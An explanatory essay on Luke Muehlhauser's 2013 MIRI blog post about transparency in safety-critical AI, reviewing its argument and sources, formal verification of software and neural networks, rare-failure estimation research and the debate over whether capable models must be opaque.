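# Luke Muehlhauser's "Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems" (2013)

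## What the post argues and what it draws on

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* is a blog post about whether people can make artificial intelligence more reliable by building it so that they can see how it works. Luke Muehlhauser published it on 25 August 2013 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, where he was then executive director. A safety-critical system, such as the controller that triggers a car's airbag, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Muehlhauser asks how easily people can inspect three families of AI methods (machine learning, evolutionary algorithms and logic-based systems) and collects what engineers and computer scientists had written about relying on them in safety-critical systems.

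Despite its title, the post is not a survey of how aviation, nuclear power and similar industries keep their machines safe. Nuclear power does not come up, and aviation comes up only twice. Flight control comes first in a list of software that engineers have checked by mathematical proof, and a footnote on confusing displays mentions Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988.

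### The setting

MIRI had recently changed its name from the Singularity Institute and given up most of its old activities. It had passed its rationality training to a separate organisation and its annual conference to Singularity University. It kept its research, which aimed to ensure that the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence goes well. In its strategy statement for the year, MIRI (2013) announced that it would shift towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that can improve itself stably and has humane values, and would not invest much in expository research, which explains existing ideas.

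The post, made up largely of other people's findings, was a sideline. In a later review of MIRI's research that year, Muehlhauser listed it among nine "in-depth analysis" blog posts, five of them his own, and estimated that such a post typically took between 10 and 60 person-hours. That is at most a week and a half of work for one person, too little to expect a systematic review of the literature.

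The claims in the post are not necessarily all Muehlhauser's own views. When he announced it on the discussion site LessWrong, under the same title, he explained that he wanted to set out "a common view" and then learn which parts of it were wrong or did not apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the post itself, he adds that a consensus in the field is hard to identify. In places it is hard to tell whether he is summarizing a view or endorsing it. For example, he says in his own voice that reliability matters more than capability in safety-critical systems.

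### Black boxes and readable systems

Muehlhauser takes his definition of a black box from Wikipedia. It is a system that people know only by its inputs, its outputs, and any regularities they can spot between the two. His example is the human brain. Observers can record inputs such as light and sound, and the behaviour that results. They also know some of the regularities, such as that people often duck when someone swings a bat at their eyes. They know much less about how the brain turns the sight of the bat into ducking, although neuroscientists have begun to work out the algorithms behind a few functions, especially vision.

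Transparent systems are at the other end of the spectrum from black boxes, and some engineers use "grey box" for anything in between. Muehlhauser doesn't formally define transparency or give a way to measure it. He uses the word for how far people can inspect a system and understand why it behaves as it does. Some systems are entirely open to inspection but are effectively black boxes because they are too complex for anyone to follow.

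His best illustration of this is in a footnote on whole brain emulation, a hypothetical copy of a brain running as software. Anyone could look up every bit of the emulation with a database search, but given the neuroscience of 2013, it would still be mostly a black box. Muehlhauser expected neuroscience to improve a good deal before anyone could build one. Much the same holds for an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers learned from examples. Anyone with the file can read the numbers, but they explain very little.

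### The argument

Muehlhauser sets out the common view in prose. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows.

1. Testing a system from outside, by giving it inputs and checking its outputs, provides some confidence that it will behave as intended.
2. If people can also inspect the workings, they can make further checks. The most demanding of these is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a precise statement of what it must do.
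3. Many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. Logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, but developers use the statistical ones more.
4. In safety-critical systems, and above all in AGI, reliability should come before capability.
5. Therefore, to make future AI safer, people should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods clearer.

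Muehlhauser judges that reliability should come before capability in these settings because a wrong decision often can't be put right. He asserts the same priority for AGI without further argument, presumably because readers of MIRI's blog already agreed.

Muehlhauser describes the conclusion as an opportunity for "differential technological development". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this term for influencing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones relative to dangerous ones, without necessarily trying to stop any. Here the hope is that methods for inspecting AI will have had a head start by the time someone builds an AI capable of great harm.

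The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because it also requires that money and effort can change which methods developers use, or how well people understand them. If the transparent methods are weaker, extra funding for them may produce well-understood systems that hardly anyone adopts. Making opaque methods clearer avoids this problem, since developers can keep using the methods they prefer. Muehlhauser recommends both approaches but does not say how to divide the effort between them.

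Muehlhauser closes with three open questions. The first is whether a method stays transparent as it grows. He suggests that 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a 200-node Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities), but the same may not be true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. The second is whether labels such as "logic-based" and "Bayesian network" reliably predict transparency, since people can write a probabilistic model of the world using either approach. The third is how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the user interface through which people inspect it.

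### The sources

Much of the MIRI post consists of quotation, and what Muehlhauser quotes is expert judgement. None of the passages reports an experiment.

The oldest comes from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. In *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977), Boden compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who knew enough magic to set the brooms to work but couldn't stop them flooding the castle. Boden asked whether some ways of writing programs would tend to keep control in human hands, and suggested that programs should be "intelligible and explicit". This advice concerned handwritten code. In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (1996), Blay Whitby applied the same concern to programs that nobody had written line by line. Whitby thought the safety problems of the older AI, which worked by search and stored knowledge, were "as nothing"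 beside those of neural networks and genetic algorithms. Whitby argued that people can test the newer kind on a number of cases but typically never find out exactly how it works.

A second body of work comes from medicine. John Fox and Subrata Das developed decision-making software at a cancer research institute and described it in *Safe and Sound* (2000). They used logic programming, in which a program consists of logical statements from which the computer draws conclusions. Fox explained in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001) that the software was for the care of real patients, so they wanted tools with a formal foundation strong enough to give some guarantee of quality. In the book's preface, Fox and Das argue for transparency when they write that designers should ask whether their systems "work for good reasons" as well as whether they work. They were not neutral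 about their method, since Fox presented the book as championing the achievements of logic programming. Fox is also the first person Muehlhauser thanks for feedback, and much of the post's material on the limits of mathematical proof comes from a 1993 paper by Fox.

Safety engineers seem to have distrusted AI more than Muehlhauser's summary of the common view suggests. His further reading includes Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, a report written in response to an email debate among safety specialists in the autumn of 2000. Harper advised anyone who had to put AI into a safety-critical system at that time to redesign the system without it. If the customer refused, the engineer should isolate the AI behind conventional components, and if that was impossible, withdraw from the project. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural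 Networks*, Kurd and Kelly reported "a complete absence of analytical certification methods" for neural networks. Because of this, neural networks typically only gave advice, if they had any safety-critical role at all.

Zeshan Kurd also wrote one of the three doctoral theses that Muehlhauser quotes. Muehlhauser takes from this 2005 thesis a passage on why neural networks are hard to interpret and why this hinders their use, but Kurd was trying to remove that obstacle. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) presents a network that represents its knowledge as fuzzy rules (rules that allow degrees of truth) and works under constraints meant to guard against known ways of failing.

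Sebastian Nusser's thesis, *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains* (2009), which Muehlhauser quotes four times, follows the same pattern. Nusser wrote that experts in safety-related fields regard "these common machine learning approaches" with suspicion because they often cannot interpret and validate what the program has learned. Muehlhauser drops "these common" but reproduces the rest of the sentence accurately. The omission matters a little because Nusser went on to propose uncommon approaches that were also machine learning.

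Nusser's remedy was to break a problem with many input variables into an ensemble of small models, each of which uses only two or three of the variables. An engineer can plot such a model and check its decisions everywhere, including in regions with no training data, where problems can otherwise go unnoticed. Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008), in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, give the example of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that performs acceptably on the available data but changes its decision arbitrarily where there are none.

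The designer first chooses a class of cases that none of the ensemble's small models may misclassify in training. The program then looks for the few variables that let a model meet this requirement with the fewest other errors. It sets aside the cases that this model correctly assigned to the other class and trains the next model on the rest. In an artificial test with three variables, the first model missed 53 of the 150 cases in the other class, and the second reduced the misses to four. When the researchers protected the other class instead, models with two of the original variables could not solve the problem, so the researchers had to construct another variable with a small neural network.

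Muehlhauser's use of Nusser is therefore fair as an account of the problem. Nusser and colleagues even took it as obvious that complex models perform better on the available data. But Muehlhauser leaves out their solution, which they reported as a good compromise between accuracy and interpretability, already used in automotive safety electronics. He does mention that some researchers are making statistical methods more transparent, and he cites a section of the thesis in a footnote, but the technique he describes is someone else's. Nusser's solution would have been better evidence for his recommendation than most of what he quotes.

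Muehlhauser also makes a small slip in terminology by applying Nusser's definition of "safety-related" systems to "safety-critical" ones. Walsch (2012), in lecture slides for the Technical University of Munich, distinguishes the two. A safety-related system may do harm only in combination with some other failure, whereas a safety-critical one tends to be dangerous when it fails alone. The slip doesn't undermine the argument, since anyone who wants transparency in the wider class of safety-related systems will want it at least as much in safety-critical ones.

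The third thesis supports Muehlhauser's point less well. He introduces a passage from Galliers (1989), *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, as an explanation of the transparency advantages of logic-based AI. (He dates the thesis to 1988, when Galliers submitted it.) He quotes her accurately, apart from some harmless splicing, but she was explaining why she had stated a *theory* in logic. The theory was about how agents in conflict negotiate, and she tried it out on a trade union negotiation and a scene from *Othello*. Logic let her readers examine each assumption and look for inconsistencies. She wrote that there was "no insistence on the use of logic as the implementation language" for any future program based on the theory.

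Galliers is therefore calling a set of axioms on paper transparent, which does not show that a running system built from logical rules would be easy to inspect. She contrasts the axioms with ordinary computer code, where the properties of the agents get mixed up with the details needed to make the program run. This supports Boden's worry about hand-written programs, but it gives little support for ranking logic above neural networks, because Galliers does not compare the two in this passage.

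Muehlhauser gives deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, only two sentences and a footnote. He presents it as another technique alongside neural networks, and the only reason he gives for its opacity is that its methods were inspired by the brain's visual system. That doesn't make them opaque, since a method could borrow from the brain and still be easy to understand. The brevity was less odd in 2013 than it looks now, because a deep network had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin only the autumn before, and nearly all the safety literature he quotes is older than that result.

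## What inspection adds to testing

Muehlhauser's argument depends on the claim that inspecting a system's internals allows checks that outside testing does not. This is easy to show for ordinary software but less obvious for neural networks, because people can learn little from reading the numbers inside them.

### Why tests miss faults

A test shows what a system does with one input, and most systems have too many possible inputs to try them all. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has about 3 × 10^38 possible input pairs. At a billion pairs a second, checking them all would take about 10^22 years. Testers therefore try a tiny sample and assume the system treats the rest the same way.

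In the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI post, one commenter illustrated the danger with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, puts smaller items on one side and larger items on the other, then does the same to each side. On a random list of a million items, this takes about 25 million comparisons. But if every pivot is the smallest or largest item left, each round puts only one item in place, and the total rises to about 500 billion comparisons. Someone who timed the program on 1,000 large random lists would almost certainly never see this, but an attacker who inspected the program could design a list that causes it every time.

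Another commenter reasonably called the example unfair, because competent testers don't rely on random lists alone. An already sorted list is an obvious test, and it triggers the worst case of the simplest version of quicksort, which always takes the first item as the pivot. But testers know to try it because they know how sorting programs work. With a less familiar program, they would have to look inside to find out which inputs to try.

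### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification covers all inputs at once. Engineers write a specification of the system's requirements in a logical language and prove that the program meets it, much as a line of algebra shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even. The MIRI post lists systems that engineers have fully or partly verified, including flight control, rail control, pacemakers, compilers (which translate code into machine instructions) and operating system kernels.

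One such kernel is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel pared down to the essentials) with about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million for Linux. In 2009, a team led by Gerwin Klein completed a machine-checked proof that seL4 meets its specification, the first for a general-purpose microkernel. Klein said in a later interview with MIRI that verifying code not designed for verification would cost significantly more. Planning for a proof also pushed the designers towards "making it obvious why the system works correctly", which Muehlhauser recognised as what he called transparency.

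Klein's team first showed that the kernel's code matched a simplified description of the kernel. Years later, they proved security properties of that description without looking at the code again. Proving integrity, a limit on what programs may alter, took a twentieth as much effort as the original verification.

The post also says that verification is perhaps best known in hardware, especially since the FDIV bug "cost Intel $500 million". This bug made the Pentium processor get some divisions wrong. The $500 million figure is slightly too high, since Intel's 1994 annual report gives a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the chips.

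Intel blamed an error in a script, which had left five entries out of a table that the chip used for division. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuitry, instead traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. On this account, 16 entries were missing, and five of them trigger the bug. If that is right, the engineers needed a proof that the chip divided correctly, because a proof that its table matched the designers' definition would have succeeded despite the bug.

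### What a proof leaves out

Most of the limits that Muehlhauser quotes are of this kind. Fox warned in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the hazards of use. Nobody can completely monitor the surroundings of a real system, and a program proved correct may still fail because of corrupted data, a user's mistake or an incompatible version of other software. Fox also thought that the methods of the time were difficult, slow and perhaps practical only for modest applications.

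Bowen and Hinchey, whom the post also quotes, made the point about cost in 1995. Their example was CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software. People often cited it as a major success for formal methods, though only about a tenth of the system had received formal treatment. This was consistent with Bowen and Hinchey's advice that developers be as formal as possible "but not more formal", and concentrate on the critical parts.

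Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who had given feedback on the post, told Muehlhauser that specialists were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, according to MIRI's (2014) paraphrase of their conversation that January. He thought it was "much harder" to find formal requirements that match what people intuitively want, and said that few people worked on this because they saw no good approach. He also doubted that anyone had conclusively shown a need to prove systems safe.

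A self-driving car shows the difficulty. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser presumed that nobody could yet write a formal requirement with the intuitive meaning of "never injure a pedestrian", and asked what engineers could formalize instead. Vassev, a software engineering researcher who had worked with NASA, suggested rules for particular situations, such as slowing to 20 mph near a school or stopping the engine if the brakes fail close to pedestrians. Each rule is precise enough to prove something about, given a way to recognise a school or a pedestrian. But a car could obey every rule and still hit someone in a situation the rules didn't cover.

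Muehlhauser also asked Vassev how much safety formal methods add. As a made-up example of the kind of answer he wanted, Muehlhauser suggested that a space probe might have a 70% chance of success with testing alone and 90% with verification as well. Vassev's intuition was that formal methods could help build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee", but he gave no figure for the same system without them, so the size of the benefit remains unclear. He was more definite that formal methods complement testing rather than replace it, partly because a formal specification helps engineers generate better tests.

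### A proof about a neural network

None of these examples is a neural network. In a 2014 MIRI interview, *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Muehlhauser quoted his summary of the post, which ends by noting that some people were making statistical methods more transparent. As an example, he cited a 2009 paper in which Luca Pulina and Tacchella, a computer scientist at the University of Genoa, proved that the output of a small trained network would always stay within set limits.

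The network had a single hidden layer of units between input and output. Each unit applied a smooth curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. No algorithm can settle every statement in a logic that includes such curves, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced the network with a coarser version that takes a range of inputs and returns a range guaranteed to contain every output. If the coarse version stays within the limits, so does the real network. If it does not, the program tries the suspect inputs on the real network. This either reveals a genuine fault or shows that the alarm was false. After a false alarm, the program makes the coarse version finer and starts again. In principle this can go on forever, but Tacchella reported that a reasonable number of rounds was often enough.

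A simplified example shows why refinement helps. The logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A network with two hidden units computes f(x) = s(4x) − s(4x − 2) for any x from 0 to 1, and its output must stay between −0.1 and 0.8. Because *s* always rises, each unit has its lowest value at x = 0 and its highest at x = 1. Subtracting the second unit's highest value from the first unit's lowest gives a lower bound on f, and subtracting the second unit's lowest value from the first unit's highest gives an upper bound.

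| Inputs | Range of s(4x) | Range of s(4x − 2) | Bounds on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.982 | 0.119 to 0.881 | −0.381 to 0.863 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.881 | 0.119 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.762 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.881 to 0.982 | 0.5 to 0.881 | 0 to 0.482 |

The bounds over the whole interval break both limits, but this is a false alarm because f always stays between 0.101 and 0.462. The figure of −0.381 combines the first unit's value at x = 0 with the second unit's value at x = 1, and x cannot be both at once. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 reduces this mismatch enough for both halves to pass, which proves the property for every x from 0 to 1, including the infinitely many values that nobody has tested.

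The proof uses the weights 4, 4 and −2, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't construct it. But no one needs to know what either unit is for. Muehlhauser asked Tacchella whether the method had made the network more transparent to programmers. Tacchella replied that it gave no further insight into which "reasoning rule" each neuron implements. The user instead learns whether the network meets its specification and, if not, which inputs make it fail, and can then retrain it around those inputs.

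People can therefore have a guarantee about a system without understanding it. One LessWrong commenter had proposed defining transparency as the ability to write down valid proofs about a system. By that standard Tacchella's network is transparent, although he could not say what its neurons do. The post's claim that inspection makes further checks possible still holds, but checks like this one only require that a program can read the weights. That weakens the case for preferring methods that people find easy to read.

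### Two objections from readers

One LessWrong commenter argued that readable code makes security reviews worse. Names, comments and even indentation suggest what code is for, so reviewers stop testing whether it does anything else. A function might be named for its original purpose, which it still serves correctly, but fail 0.01% of the time at a task someone added later. The commenter proposed having two teams write the same program separately and then test each other's finished version without seeing the code. Each team would later test a disguised copy of its own program, believing it was the other team's.

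The reply was that the objection applies to people reading code, whereas the post was chiefly about mechanical proof. A proof checker ignores comments and the meaning of function names, which answers most of the objection. In the commenter's own example, a fault appears once in 10,000 random inputs, so 1,000 tests would miss it about 90% of the time, which counts against relying on black-box tests. But people still write the specification, and a misleading name could lead them to specify the wrong thing. The commenter responded with a similar point, suspecting that checks on a design have the same problems as checks on code, though perhaps less severely.

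Another commenter wondered whether transparency had become a "lost purpose", a means people keep pursuing after losing sight of the end, which here is safety. No amount of transparency helps if a system is too complex to check. The commenter suggested building systems in layers that check themselves, or choosing tasks whose results are easy to check. For example, confirming that a list is in order is easier than sorting it.

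Someone replied that formal verification already builds in layers, because engineers prove that each part works and then that the parts work together, and they need to see the structure to do this. This is a good answer about layers, but it doesn't address the sorted list, since a program can check a list's order without access to the program that sorted it.

Klein described a version of this idea for vehicles in his interview. A complex controller drives, while a much simpler, verifiable one checks whether the vehicle is within safe limits and takes over if it is not. An autonomous aircraft might then fly home or land in a clear spot. The complex controller can be opaque. Klein warned that this does not work for everything, and it clearly needs a simple test for danger and a safe state to fall back on. Where both exist, the objection seems right, and transparency matters much more for the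 simple controller than for the complex one.

### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools for neural networks have improved a great deal since Pulina and Tacchella's paper, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. Each competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reported eleven teams and 24 sets.

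The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. It uses a far more sophisticated form of the method in the table above, calculating bounds layer by layer and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose.

The networks vary widely in size. One set of problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers it learns in training). Another set uses vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as today's language models but only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. For these, the tools have to show that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1/255 of the full scale cannot change how the network classifies a given picture. Another 18 problems use VGG-16, an image classifier near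 the top of the size range, with 138 million parameters.

The winner's 94% success rate applies to the competition's problems, which cover only part of what people would want to know about a network. The proposers designed many of the problems to be solvable, and cut down the vision transformers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. The image properties are also narrow, since each usually concerns small changes to a single picture. One image classifier in the competition was trained specifically to make such proofs easier. It classified 84% of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could show that 66% were both correctly classified and safe from small changes. The tool reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on nearly 7% of the images.

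The verifiers can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and rounding can change the answer when a network barely satisfies or violates a property. The organizers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

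### Estimating rare failures from a model's structure

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, is trying to estimate from a model's parameters how often it will fail, even if the failure is too rare to show up in tests. This is less demanding than proof. Christiano, who also gave feedback on Muehlhauser's post, writes in *Returning to ARC* that running a leading model is currently the only way to find out how often it solves a type of mathematics problem.

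Calculating a probability can reveal rare events that sampling misses. If a quantity follows the standard bell curve, a formula shows that it exceeds 3 about once in 740 times. Someone who drew 100 samples instead would most likely see no value above 3 and might conclude that it never happens. It is difficult to do the same calculation for a quantity produced by the layers of a neural network.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an early attempt to estimate how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, produce rare outputs. These outputs occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and the estimates used only about 65,000 runs of the model. One approach searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrected for sampling them more often than they normally occur. The other recorded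 the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before the output. It split each record into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real cases into about 4 billion artificial ones.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, but searching for inputs tended to do better. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the activations because a search fails if nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the artificial cases made by recombining activations give a biased estimate if two uncorrelated quantities still depend on each other.

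The Center's latest method estimates a model's average output, or the chance that an output exceeds some threshold, without running the model. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. The description includes averages, how the units vary together, and a limited set of corrections for departures from the bell curve. They calculate the estimate from the description at the last layer.

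Researchers tested the new method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, giving it about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling estimates the probability of events rarer than about 1 in 5,700 less accurately than guessing zero does. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer.

These networks, however, were untrained and had random weights. Training creates structure that the method does not track, and even on random networks, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The researchers expect the next step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

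If that worked, developers could train a model to reduce its estimated chance of catastrophe without ever seeing it fail. Winer (2026) describes this as the hoped-for plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, but lists other missing pieces, including a way to handle real-world inputs and a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which is Steinhardt's specification problem. Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

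## Whether more capable AI is harder to understand

Inspection is less useful if the systems people most want to use are hard to understand. Muehlhauser writes that there is often a "tension between AI capability and AI transparency", and quotes Nusser's thesis in support. Nusser wrote that neural networks and support vector machines can predict well but are usually hard to interpret. Rule systems, decision trees (which work through a series of questions) and linear models (which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add the results) are easier to interpret but usually predict less well.

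More capable AI might be harder to understand only because of the methods people happened to have, or capability itself might make systems hard to understand. The difference matters a great deal for AGI. Research could remove opacity that comes from particular methods, but if opacity comes with capability, the most powerful systems will be the hardest to check, however much anyone spends on transparency.

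### Three families of methods

Muehlhauser's main example from machine learning is the neural network. He quotes Rodvold (1999) on how little people can learn from its numbers, and Kurd's thesis, which describes its behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links". One weight may affect many outputs, and its effect on each depends on the other weights. But some machine learning is easier to follow. Muehlhauser quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky's point that an auditor may be able to find out why a learned decision tree produced a result, for example by tracing the questions that led to a loan refusal.

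Evolutionary algorithms, the second family, generate many candidate solutions, keep those that score best, and randomly change and recombine them to make the next generation. Mitchell (1998) wrote that evolved programs are often long, with many irrelevant parts attached to the working core. Useless parts survive because they don't lower the score. A program for calculating x² might evolve into x² + (y − y) × (a long expression). The answer is still right, but a reader has to notice that everything after the plus sign equals zero.

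Muehlhauser also quotes Fleming and Purshouse (2002), who warned that evolutionary algorithms do not guarantee results good enough to use while a system is running. This concerns the risk of relying on a random search, not transparency. Engineers can test a finished evolved design like any other.

In the third family, logic-based AI, people typically write the system's knowledge by hand as statements with precise meanings. Muehlhauser relies on Galliers's remark that axioms are open to examination, but that remark was about a theory on paper. Muehlhauser's better argument is that a logic-based program can store the assumptions behind each conclusion. If it advises against a drug, it can list the test result and the rule that led to the advice. Some logic-based systems also allow formal verification.

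These examples suggest a cause of opacity other than capability. Training and evolution usually select only for performance, so they don't favor readable systems. People who write rules by hand have to understand them at least well enough to write them. A bad evolved program can be as hard to read as a good one. If selecting only for performance is the main cause of opacity, developers might be able to train a system to be clear as well as capable.

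### The graph

Muehlhauser's only other evidence for a general trade-off is a graph from Schultz and Cronin (2003), which he describes in a footnote. Their paper is about predicting a chemical's toxicity to wildlife from its structure. The graph plots methods by robustness and transparency, and the most robust methods are the least transparent.

The footnote mentions four methods but explains abbreviations for five: genetic algorithms, neural networks, principal components analysis, partial least squares and multiple linear regression. The last three are standard statistical techniques, though principal components analysis condenses many measurements into a few and doesn't make predictions by itself. None of the five is logic-based, so the graph can't support the common view's ranking of logic above statistics.

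"Robust" here means flexible and useful on a wide variety of problems and data sets. A method that is robust in this sense is not necessarily the most accurate on a particular problem, since a flexible method can do worse than a simple one when data are scarce. Safety engineers usually want a different kind of robustness. In another footnote, Muehlhauser quotes roboticists who use the word to mean handling errors and continuing to work in abnormal conditions. The graph is not evidence that transparent methods are worse at this.

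Muehlhauser acknowledges that the sample is tiny but asserts, without further evidence, that the trend "holds more broadly". The graph reasonably illustrates how two toxicologists saw their tools, but it can't support a claim about AI in general.

### What happens to rules at scale

Muehlhauser's first open question was whether 100,000 logical rules would still be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, a program with far fewer rules, to turn customers' requirements into full specifications for its VAX computers.

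XCON was very useful but became hard to maintain. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved an estimated $25 million a year. Soloway and colleagues reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change, so Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language.

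A person could read any one of XCON's rules, but what a rule does depends on the others. Programs like it repeatedly find a rule whose conditions match the facts in working memory and carry it out, which may change the facts and trigger other rules. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 possible pairs; with 6,200, about 19 million; and with 100,000, about 5 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but maintainers need to know which ones do.

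This is an imperfect test of Muehlhauser's question, because changing a system is harder than inspecting it, and XCON's rules were instructions to act, which are messier than Galliers's axioms. But changing a rule safely requires predicting the effects, and much of the purpose of transparency is to make such predictions possible.

A Bayesian network has a similar problem. Each node needs a probability for every combination of the states of the nodes that feed into it. If all the variables are yes-or-no, a node with three inputs needs eight probabilities and a node with ten needs 1,024. A network with few links and clear labels might stay readable in small pieces even at 100,000 nodes. A well-organised set of rules might too, so the number of parts doesn't determine which is clearer.

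### What it means to query a system

Muehlhauser thought that a Bayesian network of any size had one advantage, that people can ask what it "believes" about something. For example, suppose a network records that 1% of cars have a brake fault, and that a warning light comes on in 90% of cars with the fault and 5% of cars without it. Among 10,000 cars, the light comes on in 90 with the fault and 495 without it. If someone asks how likely a fault is when the light is on, the network can calculate the answer, 90/585 or about 15%, even though nobody entered that figure.

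In the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI post, one commenter objected that such a query of a Bayesian network assumes that some node corresponds exactly to the thing being asked about, and that people know which node it is and how they know. The commenter argued that with logical rules, one can at least prove that a term is equivalent to the intended concept within some model, then ask what the rules imply about it. Someone replied that Bayesian networks can answer many queries that don't correspond to any one node, such as the probability of A given B.

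The reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the problem. The brake query works because people know which node stands for the fault and which for the light. If a program had learned the network from data and labeled those nodes 4,817 and 9,002, the answer would still be 15%, but no one would know what the 15% referred to. The logical approach has the same problem, because a proof can connect a symbol to a mathematical model, but people still have to judge whether the model fits the world.

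Muehlhauser concedes much of this in a footnote, where he writes that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that don't match human concepts may be no more transparent than a large neural network. That largely answers his second open question, whether labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict transparency. Engineers can write a trained neural network as logical formulas, one for each unit. Each formula would have a precise meaning, but the whole would be as hard to understand as the original network. Transparency seems to depend less on a system's category than on whether its parts match concepts people already have and whether people can work out how the parts combine.

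### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further and rejected the idea that more accurate models are generally less interpretable. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argued that simple models often match complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and criminal records.

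One of her example models predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. The model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that may use more than 130 pieces of information.

Rudin also criticised a graph much like Schultz and Cronin's, from the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American military research agency. It showed performance falling as explainability rose, but it was not based on real data. Rudin pointed out that comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network could produce such a trend. She added that understanding a model helps people find mistakes in their data, so transparency can improve accuracy.

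This is a strong objection to the trade-off for many of the decisions that safety engineers and courts care about, but it is much weaker for language and images. Unlike a person's age, the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A system has to build useful features before it can apply simple rules to them, and neural networks have been by far the best at this. Rudin and her colleagues built an image classifier that explains its choice by comparing parts of a picture with typical examples, with little loss of accuracy, but it used a conventional deep network to measure how alike the parts were. The leading language systems are all large neural networks, so Rudin's argument does little to refute the trade-off for the kind of AI that Muehlhauser was most worried about.

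### Training a network to be clearer

OpenAI researchers have since measured the trade-off in language models by training some to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron (a single unit of the network) had few connections to trace.

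They measured capability by how well a model predicted the next piece of code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set standard, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. At equal capability, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary one.

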